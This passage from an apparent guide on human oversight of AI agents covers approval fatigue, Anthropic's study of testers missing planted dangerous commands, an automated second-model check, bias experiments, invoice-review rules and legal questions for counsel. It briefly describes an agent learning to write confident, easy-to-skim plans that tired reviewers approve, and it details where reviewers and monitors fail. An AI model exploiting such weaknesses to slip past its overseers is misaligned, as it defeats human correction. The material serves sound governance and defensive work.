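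If the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. Before adopting this rule, a company should check what would happen if an action were refused. A payment to a supplier can usually wait until Monday, but if an agent controls a cooling system, refusing its action may cause damage.

### Other guidance from 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a separate document, takes a similar approach in its principle on human oversight. Under that principle, approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, so people should instead decide at defined points, which depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The principle also allows a company to relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

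That last suggestion needs care, because an agent can build a good record on easy cases. A thousand correct payments to familiar suppliers are weak evidence of how it will handle a convincing invoice from an impostor. A company should therefore relax approval for one type of action at a time, based on the agent's record with that type.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework for agents that work across organisations, would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or new, and those where the system has little confidence. The framework also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This is sensible because reviewers usually have to hurry to keep up with the agents.

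Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities among those that have published on agents. A company whose agents handle personal data in those countries therefore has those publications to read as well as Singapore's framework.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with. They are also easier to judge, because they show what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas a single command may mean little on its own.

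Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about operating system commands.

To find out whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a programming study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

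Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, in which a second AI system decides whether to block each one. The check blocked 937, or 89%. People caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

These figures may not apply directly to other companies. Anthropic ran the comparison to justify making the automated check its default setting. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, whereas a finance manager may check more carefully when her employer's money is at stake. The artificial environment less easily explains the decline over a session, because it was just as artificial at the beginning.

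Failure reports point to two problems with approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not contain the information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. (Some reports must involve both problems, since the figures total 111.) The study covers only reported failures, so it cannot show how often approval works. It does suggest that sending fewer requests would solve only part of the problem, and that each request should also show what will change if the user agrees.

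### Recruiters and lenders who received biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on judging people, a very different task from approving a computer command. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received money that tripled in value and chose how much to give back, which stood in for repaying a loan. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals then chose between two applicants, 12 times each. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

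About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

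Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. The fair system removed this difference, but the generic system led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair system did not remove bias over nationality, partly because the professionals overrode it to favour applicants who suited their own preferences.

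Gaudeul and colleagues reject automation bias as the explanation, because they found that people were reluctant to follow either system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points better than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A system that people are reluctant to follow can still put one group at a clear disadvantage, because a small influence on each choice can add up over thousands of choices.

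This complicates a test that IMDA recommends, which treats a low override rate (reviewers rarely reject or change what the agent proposes) as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. The test is reasonable, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are reviewing well. A recruiter who overrules the agent in a third of cases may be correcting its errors or choosing people who resemble her. To find out, the company has to look at which decisions she changed and whether the results improved.

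The experiment has several limits. It used adding up numbers in place of a real job, and the professionals earned only a few euros. The systems were simple statistical models, not agents, and they gave advice instead of asking for permission. Most of the professionals would also have earned more by following the systems, even the biased one. This makes the experiment a less pure test of fairness, but perhaps closer to real work, where recruiters also have targets to meet. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

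People may follow biased advice much more closely than this. *BiasLab* (2026) describes another hiring experiment, in which people using a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without it chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. Because the results vary so much between experiments, an employer should measure how closely its own recruiters follow an AI's advice before relying on them to correct a biased agent.

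### Green's case for institutional oversight

Legal scholars doubted human oversight before companies began using today's agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. In a 2022 revision, he also argued that such policies do harm because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable by having a person watch it, and let the agency and its supplier blame that person when something goes wrong. The Cigna doctors who signed refusals of insurance claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each fit this description well.

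Green proposed replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to control government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A private company has no such public procedure, but its board could ask for the same evidence. For instance, before the example company lets its agent reject applicants, the board might ask how many deliberately wrong rejections its recruiters noticed in a trial. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws on its experiment to recommend moving from individual oversight to an integrated system, with clear rules on when to override the AI and continuous monitoring of the results.

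One possible reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects oversight with fairness in several senses, including accountability and empathy. A driver who is about to lose her livelihood may reasonably want someone to listen to her, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a strong reason to involve a person in a dismissal, but it hardly applies to an invoice, because the supplier mainly wants the right amount on time.

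Another reply is that Green's evidence may reflect bad working conditions more than the limits of what people can do. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green's own observation that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If lack of time is the problem, a company could give its reviewers fewer cases and more time. But it should then have to show that they do better, as Green asked agencies to do.

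### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared on the rare occasions when she has to step in.

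They add that this can become a feedback loop with AI agents. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easy-to-skim plans, which give later reviewers even less reason to slow down.

This position paper draws on other people's research and contains no experiment of its own. The evidence for its claims varies in strength. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which supports the claim about fatigue but does not show that reviewers lose their skills over several years. Studies of long-term AI use are still at an early stage. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential problem and does not measure it in a working product.

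The paper recommends changes to the software and the reviewer's job. Developers could group related actions so that a person reviews a finished piece of work, and have software check whatever does not need human judgement. Employers could limit shift lengths, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also ensure that reviewers do not benefit personally from the actions they approve. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on new customers should not approve the agent's credit decisions.

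One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say no interface can make up for hours of continuous approvals. Both replies seem right, although neither shows that the paper's own remedies would be enough.

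They also acknowledge that measuring reviewers has drawbacks. Tracking how long each person takes over a case is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may adapt to the measure. If an employer rewards long review times, some reviewers will leave a file open while they do something else. Testing whether reviewers notice planted errors is harder to cheat, because they can pass only by finding the errors.

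### When reviewing fewer actions prevents more harm

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A company could have a person review all 10,000, or write rules that send her 500 and let the agent carry out the rest without review. Assume she catches 30% of the harmful actions when she reviews everything, but 80% of the harmful ones she sees when she reviews only 500. These figures are invented.

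| What the person reviews | Harmful actions she sees | Harmful actions she stops | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 500 actions that good rules select | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| 500 actions that poor rules select | 30 | 24 | 76 |
| 500 actions picked at random | 5 | 4 | 96 |

With good rules, 20 harmful actions never reach the reviewer and she misses another 16, so 36 get through. With poor rules, she works just as carefully, but 70 harmful actions never reach her. A tired person who looked at every action would then have stopped slightly more of the harmful ones.

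The share of harmful actions that a company stops is the share its rules send to the reviewer multiplied by the share of those she catches. For the good rules this is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Under these assumptions, the rules have to send her at least 38 of the 100 harmful actions to stop more than full review would.

People probably do better with fewer cases, but how much better is a guess. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that the safest policy is to send her only some of the cases. This result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers. Reviewing only selected cases can also take less time, even if each review is longer. At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours, while 500 reviews at 15 minutes each take 125 hours.

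*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people can write good rules. In this preregistered experiment, for which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, participants controlled an agent that sometimes overreached, or tried to do more than it should. Some approved each action, some used an automatic mode, and some wrote their own policy. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 19 points less than the automatic mode.

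Only 16 of those 94 people wrote policies, so the size of the gap between policies and individual approval is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 40 points. Individual approval was not very safe either, as people allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. People who wrote policies allowed 67% of the overreaching actions their rules sent to them. That difference does not prove that writing a policy makes people careless, because their rules determined which actions they saw.

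Still, the 67% is a reason to be cautious about the calculation. If the company's reviewer stopped only 33% of the harmful actions she saw, the good rules would leave about 74 harmful actions, slightly more than full review would under the original assumptions. Selecting actions for review helps only if the rules find the harmful cases and the reviewer also uses the time she gains. A company can test its rules on thousands of past cases before relying on them, which is an advantage over individual users.

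The calculation also counts every harmful action equally. If the 20 actions that the good rules miss include deleting a customer database, the company may prefer rules that catch fewer harmful actions overall but always catch that one. It could also deny the agent permission to delete databases, as PocketOS could have done.

### Which invoices a person should approve

This approach suits the example company's invoice agent because the company's records show whether most payments are right. Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a year and 100 of them are wrong or fraudulent. The company first considers having a finance employee approve the largest 500, those above €10,000. If only 30 of the bad invoices are that large, this is the case with poor rules, and 76 bad invoices get paid.

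The amount is a poor guide because a fraudster can simply stay below the limit. But someone who impersonates a supplier usually has to change the bank account to receive the money. Better rules therefore look for what a bad invoice can hardly avoid, such as new payment details or the lack of a matching order. The company might divide the work like this:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The supplier and bank account are familiar, the invoice matches the order and the delivery, and the amount is below €10,000 | The agent pays |
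| The company has already paid an invoice with the same number and amount | The payment system blocks it |
| The supplier is new, the amount differs from the order by more than 2%, the invoice is above €10,000, or several invoices fall just below that limit | An employee decides before payment |
| A supplier asks the company to use a different bank account | An employee calls the supplier on a number already in the company's records, and the agent cannot change the account |
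| The agent proposes to refuse an invoice from an individual, such as a freelance translator | An employee decides, because California may treat the refusal as a significant decision about her pay |

If the employee has time to review only 500 invoices, she cannot review every large one and every suspicious one. The company could raise the €10,000 limit for suppliers it has paid for years, as long as the order, delivery and bank account match. It should set the limits by testing them on old invoices it now knows were wrong. If the rules would have sent her 80 of the last 100 wrong invoices, they are as good as those in the calculation. Fraudsters change their methods, so the company should repeat the test with new cases.

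Finding no errors in a random sample of the payments that the agent made alone is weak evidence that the rules work. With good rules, 20 of the 9,500 unreviewed invoices are bad, and a sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. With poor rules, 70 are bad, and the same sample would contain about two. Suppliers' account statements are a useful addition because they show which invoices the suppliers believe the company has paid.

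The employee also needs to see more than the agent's summary. For an unusual invoice, her screen should show the order, the delivery record, the supplier's previous payments and the rule that stopped the payment. The company can test how well she reviews invoices by planting false ones that the payment system will not pay even if she approves them. If she approves most of them, the company should first check her workload and what her screen shows, and tighten the agent's limits until the results improve.

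## Questions to put to counsel

A lawyer needs to know what an AI agent does, to whom and where before saying whether a person must approve its actions. The twelve questions below are ordered so that later answers build on earlier ones. For example, whether a reviewer acts early enough depends on which step counts as the decision. Questions 1 to 6 come from the regimes already described. Questions 7 to 12 cover contracts, liability, staff, insurance and evidence, which oversight rules mostly leave to other branches of law. Public bodies also have to ask about their own powers.

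### 1. Which laws apply to each task, and from when?

Counsel will need more detail than "We use an AI agent in the back office", because the duties depend on the task and the people it affects. The example company should bring a one-line description of each of the agent's jobs, and a list of where the affected people live, what personal data the agent reads and when each system went live. It should also list planned changes of model, since a significant change in design can bring an older system under the EU AI Act's duties.

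The same rejection falls under different rules in Lyon, Leeds and Sacramento, and some of those rules have not taken effect yet. The company can list the rules and their starting dates in a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each place. Where a square is empty, as it will be for most suppliers' invoices, the company can skip to question 7.

### 2. Is the company a provider or a deployer?

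Under the AI Act, a provider has to design the means of oversight, and a deployer has to assign people to carry it out. To tell which role the company has, counsel needs the vendor's contract and instructions, the name on the product, and a record of anything the company has changed. The record should include any change of purpose, because a new purpose can turn a deployer into a provider.

The same documents help answer a related question about product liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has one designed, sells one under their own name or develops one for their own use. The two sets of definitions overlap but do not fully match, so counsel should apply both.

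### 3. Which step is the decision?

To answer this, the company should bring the full log of a few real cases, with the time of each step, and figures on how often the outcome changed after each step, because an organisation chart will not be enough. If the outcome almost never changes after the agent's score, the score may be the decision, as in SCHUFA. The company would then have to bring the recruiter in earlier or give her a real chance to depart from the score.

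### 4. Does any law reserve that decision to a person?

Counsel needs a list of every adverse outcome the agent can produce, including unusual ones such as closing an account. None of the example company's three tasks falls under the laws on platform workers or health insurance. If the company started to send out deliveries through an app and let the agent suspend couriers, the laws on platform workers would apply, and an employee would have to decide on each suspension.

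### 5. Does the company rely on human involvement to stay outside a regime, and can it prove that case by case?

A company that says it is not covered because a person decides needs evidence of that for each decision. Uber had reviewers but still lost on this point in Amsterdam. Counsel should pick twenty files at random, since the department that runs the agent may pick its best ones. For each file, counsel should ask what shows that the reviewer considered the case before the decision took effect. The company should also bring figures on how often the reviewers disagree with the agent and the results of any test with planted errors.

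If most of the files contain only a name and a time, the company should assume that the agent decides. It would then need safeguards in Britain and an exception in the EU. In California, it would have to give notice and usually offer an opt-out or appeal. Its duties in Colorado would not change.

### 6. Do the overseers have enough time, training and authority?

Dividing the analyst's hours by her number of cases often shows whether she has enough time to review them. If the credit agent proposes 1,000 reductions a week and one analyst has 30 hours for them, she has 1.8 minutes for each. Counsel should also see the training records, a list of who can reverse a decision without asking a manager, and the targets that determine the analyst's bonus. If the analyst has too little time, the company can hire more analysts or send them fewer cases. Where the law allows it, the company can also stop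 claiming that a person decides and run the process as automated.

### 7. Do the provider's instructions or any contracts require approval?

A contract may forbid a company from letting its agent act alone even where statute allows it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act itself requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. Other restrictions come from the terms for buying access to a model. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. Developers revise these policies often, so counsel should read the version in force.

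JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If the invoice agent pays suppliers by logging in as an employee, the company also needs to know whether its own bank takes the same position. Separate access for the agent, with its own limits, may be safer and easier to switch off.

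Promises to customers also matter, as the Minnesota suit against UnitedHealthcare illustrates. Marketing copy such as "our experts review every application" should get the same check.

If the company negotiates its own contract with a vendor, a promise that the agent will "act only within authorised parameters" leaves much undefined. In *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One*, the lawyers Loring and Baptista (2026) recommend that the contract identify the parameters, who sets them, which actions need separate approval, how the agent's authority ends and what the agent logs. The contract should also state who is responsible for actions the agent takes with the customer's login details.

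### 8. Do the agent's contracts bind the company if nobody reviewed them?

Suppose the company lets its invoice agent reorder office supplies, and the agent orders 5,000 toner cartridges instead of 50. In most of the United States, the company would not be released from the order just because no person reviewed it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 14 allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The same wording appears in Massachusetts law, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, and in California's version, reproduced by FindLaw. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual, such as a supplier's sales clerk.

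The Act's drafters had simpler software in mind, but their definition of an electronic agent does not depend on the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents that find and buy things can probably bind the people who use them.

The Act applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, as the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out. Section 14 removes only the objection that no person took part, so the supplier still has to show that the order was the company's own act. That is easy to show if the company gave the agent a login and told it to buy toner, and harder if a fraudster had taken control of the agent.

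The company could also argue that the order was a mistake. The Act lets an individual cancel some errors made when dealing with a business's electronic agent, but this does not help a business whose own agent makes the error. Under the ordinary law of mistake, much depends on what the other side knew. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. Because no person knew of the trades as they happened, the court asked what the programmer had known. A supplier whose own software accepts the toner order could likewise argue that nobody there noticed anything odd.

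English law has no equivalent of section 14. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement leaves out contract formation, among other subjects. An English court would probably ask what a reasonable supplier would have understood from the order.

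Counsel therefore needs to see what the agent can order, the suppliers' terms, and anything the company has told suppliers about its limits. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions gives the company little protection against a supplier who doesn't know about it. The company should block large orders before they leave its systems, and could tell suppliers in writing that any order above €10,000 needs a named employee's confirmation.

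#### Statements the agent makes

The Air Canada chatbot case concerned a false statement, though people often cite it as a ruling on contracts made by AI. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, but according to another page on its website, the airline did not accept requests after travel.

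Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The case has limited authority, because the tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia and its rulings do not bind courts. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so a better-prepared company might do better. But according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT similarly expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the chatbot appears to speak with the business's authority. A clear notice that AI wrote the answer and that nobody reviews its answers makes this less likely.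 If the example company's credit agent tells a customer that her limit will stay the same until June, the company should expect to answer for that promise.

### 9. Who is liable if review is missing or nominal?

Liability in negligence depends on whether someone who owed a duty of care failed to act reasonably, and whether that failure caused foreseeable harm. A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT considers a professional who does not oversee an AI system's output likely to be negligent. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) also lists inadequate human oversight among the failings that could make a professional liable.

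This is weaker than a general duty to approve each action. The statement is not binding, and under it reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). A radiologist who signs a report on a scan she has not looked at is in a very different position from a finance department that lets its system pay invoices that match an order and a delivery, where well-tested limits may be reasonable care.

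Nominal review can make a claimant's case easier. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the statement's position that an employer is liable for its employees' negligence but cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person. If an analyst approves a harmful decision without considering it properly, the claimant can point to her carelessness. If no analyst took part, the claimant has to show that the company was careless in how it set up or supervised the system. This is a reason not to put an employee's name on decisions she has no time to consider, but it does not justify removing her, since leaving a risky system unsupervised may itself be careless.

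Human review can even create liability for defamation. The UKJT suggests that a company is more likely to count as the publisher of an AI system's false statement about someone if an employee checked it before publication. Some duties also apply however careful the company was. For example, a hospital that must keep its patients safe may be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step.

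A lack of review also weakens a company's own claim against its vendor. The UKJT expects that a business's damages may be reduced if it ignored the instructions or failed to step in when errors first appeared. Liability further up the supply chain is less clear. Pinsent Masons says that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT thinks courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. A&O Shearman also calls application developers a "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass on to the model's developer the liability they owe their customers. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to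 the organisations that deploy their systems.

Negligence is a poor fit for claims by the example company's job applicants. A rejected applicant loses only money and an opportunity, and English negligence law compensates purely financial loss only in limited circumstances. She is more likely to sue for discrimination or under data protection law.

#### The new Product Liability Directive

The directive applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. A person who suffers damage from a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used professionally.

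Most of what could go wrong at the example company falls outside that list, including a lost job, a lower credit limit, a payment to a fraudster and the destruction of a firm's business records, as happened at PocketOS. The directive would apply if the company sold a household version of its agent and the agent deleted a customer's family photographs.

The directive does not require a person to approve a product's actions. Oversight still matters because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act could be such a requirement for high-risk systems, since it aims to reduce risks to health and safety. If it is, a manufacturer sued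 over a high-risk system that lacked a working stop control would have to rebut a presumption that the system was defective.

An inattentive reviewer at a customer would not reduce that manufacturer's liability either, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's failure to act. Article 15 forbids contract terms that exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The customer that employed the reviewer is not liable under the directive unless it also counts as a manufacturer or fills another role the directive lists, such as importer. National negligence law still applies to the customer.

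The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set separate rules on fault and AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back.

The company should give counsel its vendors' indemnities and a list of the harms each agent could plausibly cause, divided into injury, damaged property, lost data, lost money and lost opportunities. If the company sells an agent, it should also ask whether a major update after 9 December brings an older product under the new rules.

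### 10. Must the company consult its workers?

Consultation can determine when a system may start, so a company that leaves it until the launch may have to postpone the launch. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. This duty to inform starts with the other high-risk duties in December 2027. National law often goes further and already applies.

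In Germany, a works council must agree to guidelines on how the employer selects new staff, even if AI helped to draw them up. The recruitment agent's criteria may well be such guidelines. The council also has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Besides the agent, this covers systems that time how long each analyst spends on a file or plant errors to see whether she finds them, because these monitor her performance too.

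French employers must consult their works council before they introduce new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished the consultation.

Counsel needs to know where the reviewers and the people under review work, which bodies represent employees there, and what data the system records about each reviewer. If a council must agree, the company may have to limit how it uses that data, for instance by reporting results by team rather than by analyst. The company should make sure the remaining records can still prove individual review where the answer to question 5 requires it.

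### 11. What do insurers and professional rules demand?

Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI", meaning insurance policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. They write about healthcare, but an ordinary company can have the same problem. If the invoice agent pays €80,000 to an impostor, a crime policy written for cases where an employee is deceived may not cover the loss, because no employee was deceived. The company should describe that scenario to its broker and get a written answer on whether the policy covers it.

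The company should also check what it has already told its insurer. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must give a fair presentation of the risk when it buys cover, and an insurer may be able to reduce or refuse payment if it did not. If the company wrote "a person approves all payments" on its application form, that becomes a problem once an agent pays most invoices alone. If the insurer insists on approval above a certain amount, the company has a duty that no AI law imposes, and it should set its payment system to require approval above that amount.

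Professional rules bind individuals. The American Bar Association's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, which states adopt in their own versions, require lawyers to supervise junior lawyers and non-lawyer assistance. Thomson Reuters' *Ethical requirements* extends this to AI and concludes that lawyers must keep a human in the loop. Thomson Reuters sells a legal AI product built around such checks. Its conclusion goes a little too far if it means that a person must approve each action before the AI takes it. A partner who supervises a trainee reads the advice before it goes to the client, but does not approve each search.

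Supervision also has to continue when work is delegated. *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (English, 2026) describes an English High Court case in which work was delegated down the line, eventually to an AI system. The application was of a kind that judges nearly always decide without a hearing, but the judge called one because of concerns about misleading statements in two of the solicitors' letters to the court.

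The example company should list employees in regulated professions, such as in-house lawyers and accountants, who sign or rely on an agent's work. Mishcon de Reya expect guidance from professional bodies to influence how courts assess negligence, and note that the surveyors' institution, RICS, has already published some. The UKJT thinks a professional could be negligent for *failing* to use AI where a competent colleague would have, so a blanket ban would not remove the risk of negligence.

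### 12. Which records should the company keep, and which are privileged?

Gaps in the records can count against the party that should have kept them. A&O Shearman report that English courts may draw inferences, or treat a claimant's evidence more favourably, where a defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal accepted the customer's figure for the reduced fare because the airline offered no evidence of a different figure. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to.

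Clyde & Co's list of evidence for clinical cases works for most agents. It covers training, validation of the system, governance, audit trails, warnings, the tool's known limits and the degree of human oversight. The firm also advises clinicians to note why they used a tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with the answer for that patient. For the credit agent, the equivalent is a short record of each significant reduction, showing the data and model version, what the analyst opened, what she decided and why.

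It is harder to decide how long to keep these records. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and her right generally ends after ten years. But data protection law does not allow a company to keep thousands of rejected CVs for a decade just in case. Counsel should set a period for each kind of record. Test results and version histories contain little or no personal data, so the company might keep them longer than the personal files.

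Privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. It does not cover an agent's logs, which exist to run the business, even if the client sends them to a lawyer. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. English law protects a report written with a lawsuit in view only if the lawsuit was its dominant purpose, so a routine test of reviewers will rarely qualify. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice refused to protect exchanges with in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations.

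The company should therefore keep a lawyer's advice about a test separate from the test's factual results, and assume that an opponent will eventually read the results. If analysts missed fifteen of the twenty errors planted in a test, the company's best protection is a record of what it changed afterwards.

### An extra question for public bodies: does the power allow it?

A company may generally automate whatever the law does not forbid, but a public body needs a legal power for what it does. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) says the "first and fundamental question" is whether that power extends to automated decisions. Suppose a council wants an AI agent to decide who gets priority for social housing. If legislation gives that decision to a particular official, she is not allowed to hand it to somebody else.

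Civil servants can usually decide in a minister's name under the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 case. Sales warns against assuming that the principle extends to software, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to software. Parliament has sometimes settled the matter in statute, as in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Most statutes do not mention automation, and the legal risk is greatest where no person takes part in individual cases.

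Policy-level control brings a second difficulty. An official with discretion may follow a policy but must be willing to depart from it, and a body that applies its policy blindly unlawfully "fetters" its discretion. The council's agent might give no priority to a family whose circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Sales suggests that the law may allow AI only as an aid in such cases, for instance to flag applications for an official to examine. He also recognises that courts increasingly value consistent policies, provided that they leave room for exceptions. The council would be safer with an agent that grants clear applications and sends those it would refuse, and any unusual ones, to an official.

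An official who does decide must also ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, and *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies it to AI. In *Tameside*, a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but Lord Diplock found that the education secretary had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably without their help.

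Huq argues that where an AI system materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more the official relies on the system, the more she needs to know about it. But even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The academic lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks it can work, because information about a system's reliability may be central to a rational decision.

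Huq's view seems workable, and the council can prepare for either view. It should bring counsel the statute, its housing policy, the supplier's test results and examples of cases in which officials departed from the recommendation. If the supplier refuses to explain which data the system uses, the problem is legal as well as commercial. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority that cannot explain where its key inputs come from may struggle to defend the decision. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission plans to work on automated decisions in the public sector, so the rules may become clearer.

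### Turning the answers into a working control

Counsel's advice usually ends up in a policy, which can be accurate without controlling anything. Loring and Baptista distinguish between the control stated in a document, the mechanism that makes it work and the evidence that it worked. They test a control by its trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback.

Suppose the example company's policy reads: "Significant credit reductions are subject to human review." Nobody could tell from this sentence when the review happens or who does it. A version that an engineer could build and an auditor could test might read:

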